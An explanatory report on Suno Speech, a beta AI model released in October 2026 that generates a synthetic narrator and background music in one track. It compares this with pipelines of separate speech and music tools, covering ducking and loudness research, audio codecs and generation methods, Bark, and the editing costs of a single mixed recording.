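# Suno Speech: AI narration generated together with its background music

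## What is Suno Speech, and what was released on 1 October 2026?

Suno Speech is an AI model that turns a piece of writing, or just an idea for one, into a single audio track of a synthetic voice speaking over original background music. Its maker is Suno, an American company whose main product generates songs from written descriptions. Suno released Speech to the public on 1 October 2026 as a beta, a version people can use while the company is still working on it.

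### Suno before Speech

Suno has its headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its four founders, Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, had worked together at Kensho, an AI company for financial data that S&P Global acquired, according to Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* (2023). Their first idea, according to Contrary Research, was software for navigating and analysing music libraries. But all four played music as a hobby (Shulman had spent years in New York bands), and an after-hours project on generating music replaced that idea. In April 2023, some eight months before Axios introduced Suno's song app to readers, the company released Bark, an open-source model that turned text into a spoken voice and other audio.

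The song generator works from a description. Newsday described Shulman and Christian Steinmetz, a research scientist at the company, making a track in January 2026. They typed a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute) and the software produced a rhythm, without either of them playing anything. Users can also supply lyrics or let the software write them, and they receive a finished, mixed recording with singing and instruments. According to *Suno Guide*, an independent manual last updated on 2 December 2026, a song can run to eight minutes and each request produces two versions.

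Suno's current song models, the v6 family, came out on 9 September 2026, three weeks before Speech. Suno developed them with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno released Speech in its existing app, which already had a large audience. *Suno Guide* quotes TechCrunch's February 2026 figures of two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue.

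Text-to-speech, or TTS, is software that turns written text into a spoken voice, normally with no other sound. Adobe's *Generate speech from text* describes a typical tool. The user pastes in text or uploads a document, adjusts settings such as accent, language, speed and pitch, and gets a spoken clip. To add background music, the user has to find it elsewhere and combine it with the clip.

Suno Speech delivers the voice and music already combined, rather than as stems, which are separate recordings of each part of a track. With stems, a person can turn down the music without changing the narrator's voice.

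### The release

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, announced the release in *Introducing Speech (beta)* (Brody, 2026). He wrote that the company had spent the past month testing Speech with a small group of users and was now "opening the beta to everyone". The test therefore began around the start of September, close to the launch of v6. Brody does not say how many testers there were, how Suno picked them, or whether Speech is built on v6 or separate from it.

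Suno Speech has moved from a closed test, with a small group chosen by the company, to a public beta that anyone can join on the understanding that it still has faults. For example, Brody says its British accents sometimes turn Australian.

Suno's release notes, *What's New*, add that the feature is available on mobile and web. Press coverage agrees on the outline. Europa Press' *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026) describes a beta that followed a trial with a small group. Digimuziek's *Suno Speech* (2026), a Dutch blog post of 6 October, reports that the beta reached all users on web and mobile after a month of limited testing. Neither is much of an independent check, because Europa Press worked from Suno's own announcement and Digimuziek from other outlets' reports of it.

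*Suno Guide*, citing a Suno help article titled *What is Suno Speech (beta)?*, reports that Speech is available on all plans, including the free one, which fits the plain sense of Brody's "everyone". Suno often reserves features for subscribers, and its release notes don't specify which plans include Speech. They do specify this for some other features, restricting v6 and its experimental sibling v6-wild to paid users and listing a later feature as available on all plans.

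### Making a track

According to Brody, the user types an idea, a poem or some other finished text, then describes the voice and the musical style, and Speech produces the track. The request is probably free text, much as it is for songs, since Brody uses the verb "describe". Digimuziek writes of choosing a voice, which might suggest a menu of named narrators like those in many TTS tools. Europa Press adds that users can choose the accent.

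Take one of Suno's own suggestions, a bedtime story over soft piano. Suppose a parent types in this:

> Every night the lighthouse keeper's cat climbed ninety-nine steps. Tonight she stopped at fifty. The moon had reached the window first, and there was nothing left to light. She curled up on the stair, and the sea went quiet.

For the voice the parent asks for an older woman, unhurried, with an Irish accent. For the music: soft solo piano, slow, no drums.

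The parent specifies nothing else. Brody's instructions mention no control for the remaining choices, so the model appears to determine them, including how long the narrator pauses after "fifty" and whether her voice drops on the last word. For the music, these choices include the key and notes, whether the piano starts before or during the first sentence, how loud it is beneath the voice, and how it ends once the story is over, after about twenty seconds at an ordinary reading pace. This is an inference from the steps Suno describes, as the company has not published a list of what the model decides. The parent can presumably influence some of these choices through the wording of the description, and "unhurried" is already an attempt to do so.

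Finer control than that might be possible. People who make songs with Suno often write directions in square brackets among the lyrics, to mark a verse or ask for a whisper, and someone making a story could try asking for a long pause the same way. But *Suno Guide* finds no official documentation of these tags even for songs, so they can't be relied on for Suno Speech.

The parent could also have typed only the idea, "a bedtime story about a lighthouse cat", and left the words to the software. Suno does not say what writes them. Its mobile app offers a choice of lyrics models for songs, and Speech may use a similar model to write the script first, or one model may produce both the words and the audio. This makes a big difference to users, because they can check the voice's reading against a finished script, but if they type only an idea, they have no script to check against until the software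 has written one.

Suno Speech returns voice and music in a single recording. According to the release notes, the speech and its soundtrack are made "together, in one take", and Brody bills Speech as the first model to do this. Each request may well return two versions, as a song request does.

### What Suno suggests people make

Brody's examples are mostly domestic and humorous. Suno's staff turned friends' text messages into overproduced dramatic readings and added epic scores to ordinary voice notes. They also made meditations, poems, pep talks, and bedtime stories for their children. The release notes also list hype speeches over stadium drums and a grocery list in the style of ASMR, a genre of quiet, close-up sound that some listeners find relaxing. Brody compares these uses to the songs people already make on Suno for birthdays, weddings and private jokes, and places them in the category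 the company calls "creative entertainment".

The professional uses suggested for Speech, podcast introductions and meditation or sleep audio, come from Digimuziek rather than Brody's post. The post also doesn't mention audiobooks, advertising or corporate narration, which are the obvious commercial uses for a synthetic narrator.

Brody does not explain how the staff used Speech with voice notes, which are recordings, when the steps in his post begin with typing. Either the staff typed out the notes and had a synthetic voice perform them, or Speech can also add music under a recording of the original speaker. The first explanation fits the rest of the description better, since Brody presents Speech throughout as generating both the voice and the music. Suno has a feature for a user's own recorded voice, called Voices, but the release notes describe it as a way to sing on songs and do not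 connect it with Speech.

### Length, cost, languages, editing and downloads

Brody's post and the release notes give no figures or rules for any of these five. Suno's terms for songs are much better documented and show what a user might reasonably expect, but nothing in the announcement extends them to spoken audio.

Suno limits songs to eight minutes. If the same limit applied to Speech, a narration could run to about 1,200 words at 150 words a minute, a common pace, which is ample for a poem but short for a story. Suno may have set a different limit for Speech during the beta.

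Suno limits song generation with credits. According to *Suno Guide*, a request that produces two songs uses ten credits. Free accounts receive 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, and the $10-a-month Pro plan includes 2,500 a month. The guide's table of credit charges lists songs, stem separation, images and video, but not Speech. Digimuziek also found no price or free allowance for Speech in the reports it used.

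Suno's announcement does not list the languages Speech supports, and the only evidence is one attempt in Dutch. Digimuziek's writer called the result a disaster and linked to the recording. The post still ends with a note, evidently left by the chatbot that drafted it, that its author had not been able to try Speech and that a Dutch example would make the piece stronger. Most likely the blogger took the advice, ran the test and forgot to delete the note. One failed attempt does not show which languages Suno meant to support, but it is a reason to test a language before relying on it.

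Editing matters for narration because a single mispronounced name can spoil a story written for a particular child. Song users on v6 can change one word of a lyric without altering the rest of the recording, and paying subscribers can replace a section. Subscribers can also split a finished song into two stems, the voice and everything else, for ten credits a stem, which would help if the piano in a bedtime story were too loud. However, Suno describes all of these functions in terms of songs. If they do not work on Speech tracks, users would have to regenerate the whole track to fix one word, and the parts they liked might change.

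Since 3 September 2026, Suno has capped song downloads at 20 a month on Pro, 60 on the $30 Premier plan and 120 on the $120 Platinum plan. Free accounts have no monthly allowance. They get only occasional trial downloads, plus whatever remains of seven lifetime downloads for people who had joined before that date. A parent on the free plan might therefore be able to make the lighthouse story and play it in the app but not save the file. Users can evidently share a finished track by link, since the one in Digimuziek's post leads to the Dutch recording on Suno's site.

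### Shulman's remarks, and the two months since

The morning after the release, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported comments by Shulman, Suno's chief executive. He said that people could write their own poem and add beautiful background music to it, and that Suno wanted to be the destination for every kind of creative entertainment. The article describes Speech as a way to add music to poems and speeches, but the model also supplies the voice.

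It does not say where Shulman was speaking. He may have been at Screentime, Bloomberg's conference on the entertainment business, and Digimuziek lists a Bloomberg report of 1 October among its sources. But neither article mentions the conference, so it is unconfirmed whether he spoke there or gave a demonstration on stage.

After the launch, Suno added albums and shared workspaces in October, then a connector that lets chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT make songs in Suno. In November it added a daily songwriting challenge. Its release notes list no changes to Speech since the launch, and *Suno Guide* still listed it as a beta on 2 December.

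## How is narration set to music with separate tools?

People who set narration to music without a model like Suno Speech use a pipeline, a chain of separate tools. A person or a program directing the tools finishes the script, generates the voice, finds or generates the music, aligns the two, lowers the music's volume while the narrator speaks, and sets the loudness of the finished track.

### Script and voice

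A script for a synthetic voice includes directions as well as words. In Firefly, Adobe's set of AI tools, a user can correct the pronunciation of a name, assign a tone to a passage and preview a few words before generating the whole recording, according to Adobe. The user can also insert pauses of 0.25 to 3 seconds, according to Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text* (2025). The parent with the lighthouse story could use one to set how long the narrator waits after "fifty".

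The TTS model then turns the text into sound. Many current models also take a short recording of a voice to imitate, and some accept a written instruction about the style of delivery. Some TTS models, much like language models, predict a sequence of codec tokens, numbers that each stand for a very short piece of sound, and a decoder turns the sequence into audio. Others use latent diffusion, which starts from random noise in a compressed form of audio and removes the noise in steps until speech remains. The TTS model in *AudioChat* (2026) does this in 64 steps. With either method, the model has learned from recordings of people where to pause and which words to stress, but in a pipeline it receives no information about the music.

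The exact length of a spoken line is unknown until the model generates it, which is a good reason to make the voice before the music. *Audio-Oscar* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures each spoken line, then sets a timeline for the music and sound effects.

### Lining up the music

The music can come from a library or a generator. Instrumental music is the safer choice. *Familiarity of Background Music Modulates the Cortical Tracking of Target Speech* reports that 17 listeners understood speech less well over music than in silence, and even less well when the music included singing. Knowing the songs made no clear difference to comprehension.

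The editor then decides which words should coincide with which moments in the music. Suppose the piano piece for the lighthouse story runs at 70 beats per minute with four beats to a bar, so each bar lasts 4 × 60 ÷ 70 = 3.43 seconds. The piano starts alone at zero seconds, and the last sentence, "She curled up on the stair, and the sea went quiet", begins at 22.0 seconds. The editor wants that sentence to start with a new bar, where the chord often changes, but the next bar begins at 24.0 seconds, two seconds after the sentence does.

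The editor can fix this by starting the music two seconds earlier, and the only drawback is a longer piano introduction. Alternatively, the editor can lengthen the pause before the last sentence by two seconds to match the piano. Speeding up the piano is less attractive, because bringing that bar forward to 22.0 seconds would require a tempo of about 76 beats per minute, 9% faster than the slow piece the parent asked for.

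Moving the music fixes only one line, though. If "Tonight she stopped at fifty" already fell on a bar, the shift would move it two seconds off the bar. A long script with many such lines needs a separate pause or musical edit for almost every one. Joint generation, in which one model produces both voice and music, might remove this work.

### Ducking

The piano can be fairly loud when it plays alone, but it has to get quieter when the narrator speaks. Lowering it automatically is called ducking. According to *Artificially Synthesising Data for Audio Classification and Segmentation* (2021), radio producers duck music with volume automation, which follows a curve of volume changes over time, or with side-chain compression, in which the voice track's signal controls the music's volume.

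*Preferred Levels for Background Ducking to Produce Esthetically Pleasing Audio for TV* (Torcoli, Freke-Morin and colleagues, 2019) describes four timings for lowering music under speech. The attack is the time the music takes to fall, and the release is the time it takes to come back. The shift is how long before the first word the fall begins. The hold keeps the music low through short gaps in the speech, so that it doesn't rise in each one. For half of the test clips, the attack, release and shift were each 0.5 seconds, and the hold was 1.5 seconds.

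With those settings, the piano would swell during the longer pause in the lighthouse story, which should be the story's quietest point. If the narrator is silent for 2.5 seconds, the piano stays low for 1.5 seconds, rises to full volume over the next half second, and immediately starts to fall again for the last sentence. The editor would need a longer hold to prevent this.

Ducking depth is measured in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. A change of *d* decibels multiplies the amplitude, the size of the sound wave, by 10^(*d*/20). Lowering the music by 20 dB therefore multiplies its amplitude by 10^(−1), or one tenth, but the music sounds only about four times quieter, according to *Understanding Success Criterion 1.4.7* from the web standards body W3C.

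### How loud can the music be?

Engineers usually compare voice and music in loudness units (LU), which account for the ear's greater sensitivity to some frequencies. Turning a sound down by 1 dB lowers it by 1 LU. *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* (Torcoli, Halimeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intelligibility, which is whether listeners can identify the words, from the effort of listening. People can catch every word and still find listening hard work, so music can be too loud well before they start missing words.

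The best evidence on narration over music comes from Torcoli and colleagues' study of ducking, which means lowering the background sound while someone speaks. In 12 television documentaries from the UK, Germany and France, the narrator was mostly 10 to 15 loudness units (LU) louder than the ducked music. The researchers also asked 22 people without known hearing loss to rate nine mixes of each of 12 short clips. Six clips had music and six had background sounds such as street noise. For the music clips, the middle half of non-experts' preferred loudness differences ran from 6.5 to 15.4 LU. Across all the clips, listeners who were not audio experts preferred a difference 4 LU larger than the experts did, which matters because experts usually make the mixes. The researchers recommend a difference of at least 10 LU between narration and music.

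The study also reviews earlier guidance, which is more lenient. German public broadcasters ask for a difference of at least 7 loudness units (LU) between dialogue and background, and the Digital Production Partnership, which sets technical requirements for British television, asks for 4 LU.

These figures describe what listeners found comfortable. The researchers also used a computer model to estimate the gap at which a listener could only just follow every word, and non-experts typically preferred a gap about 18 LU wider. But the participants were mostly in their twenties and sat in quiet rooms with good loudspeakers. Someone listening on a phone in a noisy room would probably want the music lower.

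People with hearing loss can need speech to be much louder relative to background noise. *Speech understanding in diffuse steady noise* (Bestel, Legris and colleagues, 2022) tested 297 French-speaking adults without hearing aids to find the speech level at which each could repeat sentences with 50% accuracy against steady noise. People with typical hearing could do this when the speech was, on average, 7.6 dB quieter than the noise. For those with mild loss, the speech could be only 3.8 dB quieter. For those with moderate loss, it had to be louder than the noise, by 3.3 dB in the less severe group and 8.8 dB in the more severe one.

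If those results carried over to music, many people in the last group would miss almost half of the story at a gap of 10 LU. They probably don't carry over exactly, since steady noise covers speech continuously and a soft piano doesn't. Still, a difference of 16 dB between the groups is too large for one mix to suit everybody. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) cites a gap of about 11 dB as acceptable to older people who use hearing aids. W3C's strictest level, AAA, requires spoken recordings to have a background at least 20 dB below the voice, no background at all, or a way to switch the background off.

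Suppose the narration measures −20 LUFS, or 20 LU below the reference level of a digital recording, and the piano alone measures −22 LUFS. To reach the recommended gap of 10 LU, the editor lowers the piano by 8 dB, to about 40% of its original amplitude. To reach W3C's gap of 20 dB, the editor lowers it by 18 dB, to about an eighth of its original amplitude.

Last, the editor measures the loudness of the whole track and turns all of it up or down to a target, typically −23 LUFS for European television. This keeps one programme from being much louder than the next, but it changes voice and music by the same amount, so it can't fix a poor balance between them. An average over the whole track can also hide a few seconds in which the music drowns out the narrator, so meters also measure loudness over windows of 3 seconds and 0.4 seconds.

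### What separate stems allow

A pipeline keeps the voice and the music as separate stems, so an editor can change either one alone. If the narrator mispronounces a name, the editor can regenerate that sentence and put it back over the same piano. If a child tires of the piano, the editor can put a harp under the same reading. A Spanish version needs only a new voice stem, but the translated sentences will rarely last as long as the originals, so the editor will have to line up and duck the music again. For a grandparent with hearing loss, the editor can lower the music by 10 dB.

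Suno Speech delivers a single mixed recording, which makes all of this harder. Duan and colleagues raise the same objection to models that generate sound already mixed. Software can partly undo the mixing. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes neural networks that estimate the speech in a finished soundtrack so that the background can be lowered by 20 dB. The quality depends heavily on the network used.

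Software that separates speech from music after they have been mixed may be good enough for turning the music down. In a bachelor's thesis, *Dialogue Enhancement in Object-based Audio* (Straninger, 2020), people over 65 adjusted the balance between speech and background sound in television clips. They made the speech louder relative to the background than it was in the original mix, and were about as satisfied with speech separated by software as with the true separate tracks. Replacing a word is harder, because the new word has to match both the old voice and any music left in the separated speech.

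### Products and research systems that use separate models

Adobe Firefly has separate generators for music, speech and sound effects, each with its own model. Adobe made all three available to everyone in August 2026. The music generator fits a track to the length and mood of a user's video. For the voice, users can choose a model from ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic speech, instead of Adobe's. The narration then combines one company's voice with another's music. ElevenLabs also has its own music generator, Eleven Music, which is a different model from the ones it uses for speech.

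In several research systems, a language model does the editor's job. An early example is *WavJourney* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 listed every line of speech, piece of music and sound effect, with a volume for each. A conventional program then called a separate model for each item. Bark, Suno's open-source speech model, produced the voice, and MusicGen produced the music. WavJourney generated the speech first, measured it, and made background music to fit. The instructions to GPT-4 gave −15 LUFS as an example for speech and −35 for music, a gap twice the minimum that the ducking study had recommended in 2019. A ten-second clip took about 53 seconds to make on one graphics card. Liu and colleagues warn that sound assembled from separate parts can seem artificial, particularly when several musical tracks have to agree on beat, chords and melody.

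*PodAgent* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the words and voices of podcasts. Language models play a host, the guests and a writer, another picks a suitable voice for each speaker, and the TTS model CosyVoice2 reads the script. Music and effects come from separate models, as in WavJourney, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the placement of these sounds needs improvement. In *PodEval* (2025), an evaluation of podcast generators, PodAgent scored well on the balance between speech and music and on how well the two suited each other, though the best human-made podcasts did better.

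Two systems from 2026 add checking and revision. One is *AuDirector* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which again uses separate models for the voice, music and effects. A critic model scores the parts and sends weak ones back. The user can then type a request, such as lowering the music, and the system regenerates only the affected parts. It carried out 90% of 200 such requests correctly, including 96% of volume changes and 84% of requests to insert or delete sounds. The researchers checked the changes to the underlying script, so the figures don't measure how good the revised audio sounded.

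Audio-Oscar also checks the complete mix for problems such as music that masks the voice, then adjusts individual parts and mixes them again. On scenes described only in text, it produced 84% of the required sounds, compared with 72% for WavJourney with the same language model.

*AudioChat* uses a pipeline to create data for a single model that handles different kinds of sound together. In the pipeline, a language model writes stories and directs separate speech and sound models to turn them into audio.

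## How can one model generate a voice and its music together?

The only technical fact Suno has disclosed about Speech is that a single model makes both the voice and the music. Brody's post does not describe the model's architecture (its parts and what each one computes) or how the model represents sound, and Suno's release notes have added nothing technical since. Suno was no more open about its song models three weeks earlier, when *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) described them by their uses and called them faster and more expressive.

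*业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, goes further. It calls the model "end-to-end" and contrasts it with making a TTS voice first and adding background music afterwards. The article introduces this with a word meaning "reportedly" and names no source.

"End-to-end" usually means that one trained system turns the input into the final output, with no separately built stages. Brody doesn't claim this in his post. His description would fit a network that produces the finished mix directly, one that produces two matching tracks for software to add together, or several networks run in sequence that Suno calls one model.

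Suno's song generator gives a reason to doubt the strictest reading of "end-to-end". In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a 2026 interview that predates Speech, Shulman explained that language models write a song's lyrics from the user's idea. Suno also expands the requested style into more detailed cues before the audio model produces sound. If Speech works the same way, a parent who types only "a bedtime story about a lighthouse cat" is using at least two models, and "end-to-end" could describe only the step from script to sound.

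### Predicting sound piece by piece

Most audio generators either predict codec tokens in order or start from noise and refine it. Token prediction needs a codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, a codec from Meta that Suno later used in Bark. For sound recorded at 24,000 samples a second, EnCodec's encoder turns every 320 samples into a list of numbers called a frame, which makes 75 frames a second. A quantiser replaces each frame with tokens, and a decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

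Each token is the position of an entry in a codebook, a table of 1,024 patterns that EnCodec learned in training. Since 2^10 = 1,024, a token takes 10 bits to store. One of EnCodec's settings uses 6 kilobits a second, and the number of tokens follows from that:

- 6,000 bits ÷ 75 frames = 80 bits a frame
- 80 bits ÷ 10 bits = 8 tokens a frame
- 75 frames × 8 tokens × 60 seconds = 36,000 tokens a minute

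*SoundStream* (2021), which describes an earlier codec, uses the same 80-bit frame to explain why one codebook isn't enough. A single table covering every 80-bit value would need 2^80 entries, about a million billion billion. Both codecs instead use several small tables. The first supplies the closest match to the frame, and each later table supplies the closest match to the error that remains. Eight such tables have only 8,192 entries in total.

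The lighthouse story has 39 words. A 25-second recording of it, piano included, comes to 15,000 tokens.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can generate such a sequence. It estimates the probability of every possible next token given the request and the tokens so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This is autoregression. If *c* is the request and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the first three tokens, then

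*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *c*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *c*),

where the bar means "given". The story would need 15,000 of these factors.

The codec compresses the voice and piano together instead of giving each its own tokens, so a frame in which the narrator speaks over a chord is still eight tokens. When the model reaches the pause after "fifty", the earlier tokens contain both how the narrator spoke the word and the piano phrase beneath it, so the next sound can depend on both. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of this type, which uses one shared set of tokens for speech and other audio and can generate a voice within a background scene.

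Shulman told the podcast Latent Space in early 2024 that Suno has to generate tokens as fast as people listen to them, and that this would probably keep its models well below the size of the largest language models. At the EnCodec setting above, that is 600 tokens a second. A model can take fewer steps by predicting all eight tokens of a frame at once, so that a minute of audio takes 4,500 steps. Défossez and colleagues did this in a small transformer they used for further compression, but this method ignores how the eight tokens in a frame relate to one another.

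### Refining noise

Diffusion models usually work on compressed sound too, but they keep each frame as a list of ordinary numbers instead of replacing it with tokens. They also refine a whole passage at once.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSonate*, use a close relative called flow matching for speech, music and sound effects. In the simplest version of flow matching, training mixes a real recording *a* with noise *n*:

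*x* = (1 − *t*)*n* + *ta*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recording. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *a* − *n*, the direction from the noise to the recording. To make something new, the software starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

If the training recordings contain narration over music, each generation step shapes both the voice and the music. The model can adjust the opening bars of the piano to suit the last sentence of the story, whereas an autoregressive model can't revise sound it has already produced.

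A model can also combine the two designs. *MiDashengLM-Gen* (2026) describes one that generates a recording piece by piece, in order, like a language model, but uses flow matching for each piece. This lets recordings vary in length.

Suno chose autoregression for songs. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that most early music technology made only 10 or 12 seconds at a time, and that Suno accepted duller sound so it could make whole songs. Autoregression would also suit Speech, since a bedtime story needs several minutes, but Suno has not said whether Speech uses it.

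### Bark, Suno's open model from 2023

Bark's design is public because Suno published its code and trained networks. However, Suno released Bark three and a half years before Speech and has not said that the two share anything.

Suno's *Bark* (2023) consists of three transformers in a row, though its documentation calls it a "text-to-audio model". According to its model card, each transformer has either 80 million or 300 million parameters, depending on the version.

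1. **Text to semantic tokens.** A transformer reads the text and predicts semantic tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000. They represent the content of the recording in outline, without the detail needed to play it. Coqui's *Bark*, a set of configuration values for running the model in Coqui's speech software, puts the rate at about 50 a second.
2. **Semantic to coarse tokens.** Another transformer predicts tokens from the first two EnCodec codebooks, 150 a second in all. These are enough for a rough version of the sound.
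3. **Coarse to fine tokens.** The last transformer fills in the other six codebooks. Hugging Face's *Bark* documentation explains that it does so in repeated passes, each building on the codebooks already complete. It can use later tokens as well as earlier ones, since the rough version already covers the whole clip. EnCodec's decoder then produces the audio.

Because the semantic tokens come at a steady rate, Bark's first stage would set the length of the pause after "fifty" before the model produced any playable sound.

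Bark works best with about 13 seconds of speech, which takes about 650 semantic tokens. Coqui's settings give it a window of 1,024 tokens, which must also hold the text. The 25-second lighthouse story would take about 1,250 tokens, so a user would have to generate it in parts and join them.

According to Suno, Bark could produce realistic speech in 13 languages, as well as laughter, sighs, crying, music, background noise and simple sound effects. Suno wrote in the documentation that the model "doesn't see a difference between speech and music". Bark sometimes sang text that the user wanted spoken, and putting musical notes around the words made singing more likely. It could also depart from the script altogether. Suno warned that the output might be anything from perfect speech to several people arguing at a baseball game, recorded with bad microphones.

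Bark could therefore put a voice and other sounds into one recording, but its users had little control over the combination. They could choose a preset speaker or add a tag for music. The documentation describes no way to ask for an older Irish narrator and, separately, for slow piano with no drums.

### What Shulman has said about Suno's later models

In the 2024 interview with Latent Space, Shulman said that Suno's music models predict the next small piece of audio, as a language model predicts text. He said the company's "secret sauce" was largely in how it turns audio into tokens, and that the method was at least similar to open-source ones. The tokens had to reproduce speech, background music and singing. So Suno was working on a way to represent narration over music more than two years before it released Speech.

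In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that the song models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments". Suno treats everything as sound and doesn't give the models a list of notes or instruments, because a model limited to the twelve notes of Western music could never play anything between them.

In the same interview he described that sound as a wave with 48,000 samples a second, which seems to conflict with his earlier account of tokens. But he also credited Suno's early progress to compressing audio very efficiently. The most likely explanation is that Suno still compresses the wave into tokens and predicts those, and that he was contrasting sound waves with written music.

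If Speech was developed from these models, it can predict a narrator over a piano much as they predict a singer over a band. That would explain why a song company could build it. This is an inference, since Shulman was talking about songs.

### What the voice and music gain from depending on each other

Let *v* be the voice recording, *m* the music, and *c* the request, including the script. Independent tools draw the voice from *p*(*v* | *c*) and the music from *p*(*m* | *c*). A joint model draws both from *p*(*v*, *m* | *c*), the distribution of voice and music pairs given the request.

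Suppose that good producers record the lighthouse story in two ways. In half of their versions the narrator pauses for a long time after "fifty" and the piano fills the gap with a short melody. In the other half she barely pauses and the piano keeps to quiet chords. Each tool in a pipeline could learn its own part perfectly and still combine the parts badly:

| Pause after "fifty" | Piano | Producers' versions | Independent tools |
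|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Melody | 50% | 25% |
| Long | Quiet chords | 0% | 25% |
| Short | Melody | 0% | 25% |
| Short | Quiet chords | 50% | 25% |

Half of the independent tools' tracks either have a melody that runs into the next sentence or have a long, nearly empty gap, and a perfect joint model would produce neither.

A pipeline can avoid the problem as well. By the ordinary rules of probability,

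*p*(*v*, *m* | *c*) = *p*(*v* | *c*) × *p*(*m* | *v*, *c*).

The right-hand side describes a pipeline that generates the voice first, then gives the recording to a music generator as input. The generator plays the melody during long pauses and only the chords during short ones. The results match the producers' versions exactly, though the pipeline uses two models instead of one. The gain comes from letting the music depend on the voice, and joint generation is only one way to do that.

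The music can match the voice exactly only if the music generator receives everything about the voice that should affect the music. Audio-Oscar, the system that measures each spoken line before planning the music, passes on timings. These are enough in this example, where only the length of the pause matters, but not if the piano should soften as the narrator's voice drops on "quiet".

The voice model must also have learned how people read when music will accompany them, because those are the readings that *p*(*v* | *c*) covers in the equation. A TTS model trained on plain audiobooks might choose the long pause only 10% of the time. A music generator that is given the voice would still match the music to the voice in each track, but only 10% of tracks would be the version with the melody, instead of 50%.

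A more detailed request *c* narrows the gap between independent tools and a joint model. If *c* specifies a two-second pause and a melody to fill it, separate voice and music tools can both follow the instruction. An editor who plans the timing by hand supplies that detail.

A single model can still generate a voice and its music independently. *MiDashengLM-Gen* points out that many models use the same network for speech, music and effects but generate each separately, without coordinating timing or loudness. If a user asked such a model for the narration and then for the piano, the two could fit together as badly as if they came from different companies' tools.

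All of this assumes the models have learned their probabilities perfectly. In practice, a joint model could coordinate the pause and the piano well but still pronounce the words worse than a specialised TTS model.

### What one mixed recording costs

A finished mix is the sum of the voice and the music, *v* + *m*. The sum alone doesn't determine the parts, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten. Separation software estimates the parts from what voices and instruments usually sound like, so some of the piano may stay in the voice stem, or some of the voice in the piano stem.

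According to Suno's *Can I separate the vocals and instruments from my songs?*, the company's first stem tool worked on a finished song "rather than separating during the creation phase", so the result might not sound perfect. This fits Shulman's remark that the models don't distinguish vocals from instruments.

Suno has since improved the tool. *How do I get stems?* lists an automatic mode that produces up to 12 stems for 50 credits, and another that lets Premier subscribers choose from nearly 100 instruments. Separating narration from its music requires only the simpler split into the voice and everything else, though Suno's tools may not accept Speech tracks. A user with a downloaded file could instead use an outside tool such as Adobe's *Remove music from audio or video*, which divides a mixed recording into speech, music and ambience.

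A model could generate a voice and its music together and still keep them as separate stems, by predicting one stream of tokens for each and letting each stream depend on the other. At the EnCodec setting above, that would double the count to 72,000 tokens a minute. Suno may do something like this internally, but it hasn't said so, and users receive only the mix.

Edits are also harder. According to Suno's *Can I replace a section of a song?*, users change a lyric by highlighting a section, rewriting the words, and choosing between two new versions. They then receive a new complete song that includes their choice. If Speech worked this way, changing "fifty" to "sixty" would also replace the piano beneath that sentence, which might remove a melody the child liked. The new notes would also have to join up with the old ones at both ends.

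A pipeline whose music generator takes the voice as input has a milder form of this problem. If the piano part was generated to fit a long pause and the new reading has a short one, the old part no longer fits. The more closely the voice and music are connected, the harder it is to change one alone. But the user still has both stems, and can keep the old piano part and accept a slightly worse fit.

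Music can also mask words, and a single mix makes this harder to prevent. An editor with separate tracks for the voice and each instrument can turn down the piano alone. Suno has described no such control for Speech, so the user can only ask for quieter music and try again. Training a model to predict tokens teaches it to produce audio that resembles its training recordings, but doesn't check whether a listener can make out each word. People often put up with missing a lyric in a song, so a model trained mainly on songs might make the music too loud for a story.

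The codec can add to the problem if the narrator and the piano share the same eight tokens in each frame, because louder or busier music then leaves less capacity for the faint consonants that distinguish words.

User feedback may correct some of this. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno collects data on what its users prefer and trains its models on it, and too much music is easy to dislike. But these users have often written the script, so they know what the narrator is saying and may not notice when a word is too hard to hear for a child hearing the story for the first time.

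## How good are the results, and does joint generation improve them?

Suno has published no error rates or listener ratings for Speech, and no outside benchmark or full review appears to have come out by early December 2026. The only direct evidence is two faults that Suno admits and one user's failed attempt in Dutch. So far, only tests of other models can address whether joint generation helps, and most of those models make songs.

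### The known faults of Speech

In the launch post, Brody warned that British accents can "wander off to Australia and back", which suggests that an accent can change partway through a track. He also warned that dramatic pauses may be very dramatic, but gave no figures for how often either fault occurs. Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *Le générateur de musique par IA Suno ne s'arrête plus au son*, described the company's own assessment of quality as mixed.

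The music may contribute to the pauses. Singers often rest for several bars while the instruments play, and four bars last almost 14 seconds at 70 beats per minute, the tempo of the lighthouse story's piano. A model that learned mainly from songs could leave a similar gap after "fifty". This is a guess, since Suno has not explained the fault and ordinary TTS models misjudge pauses too.

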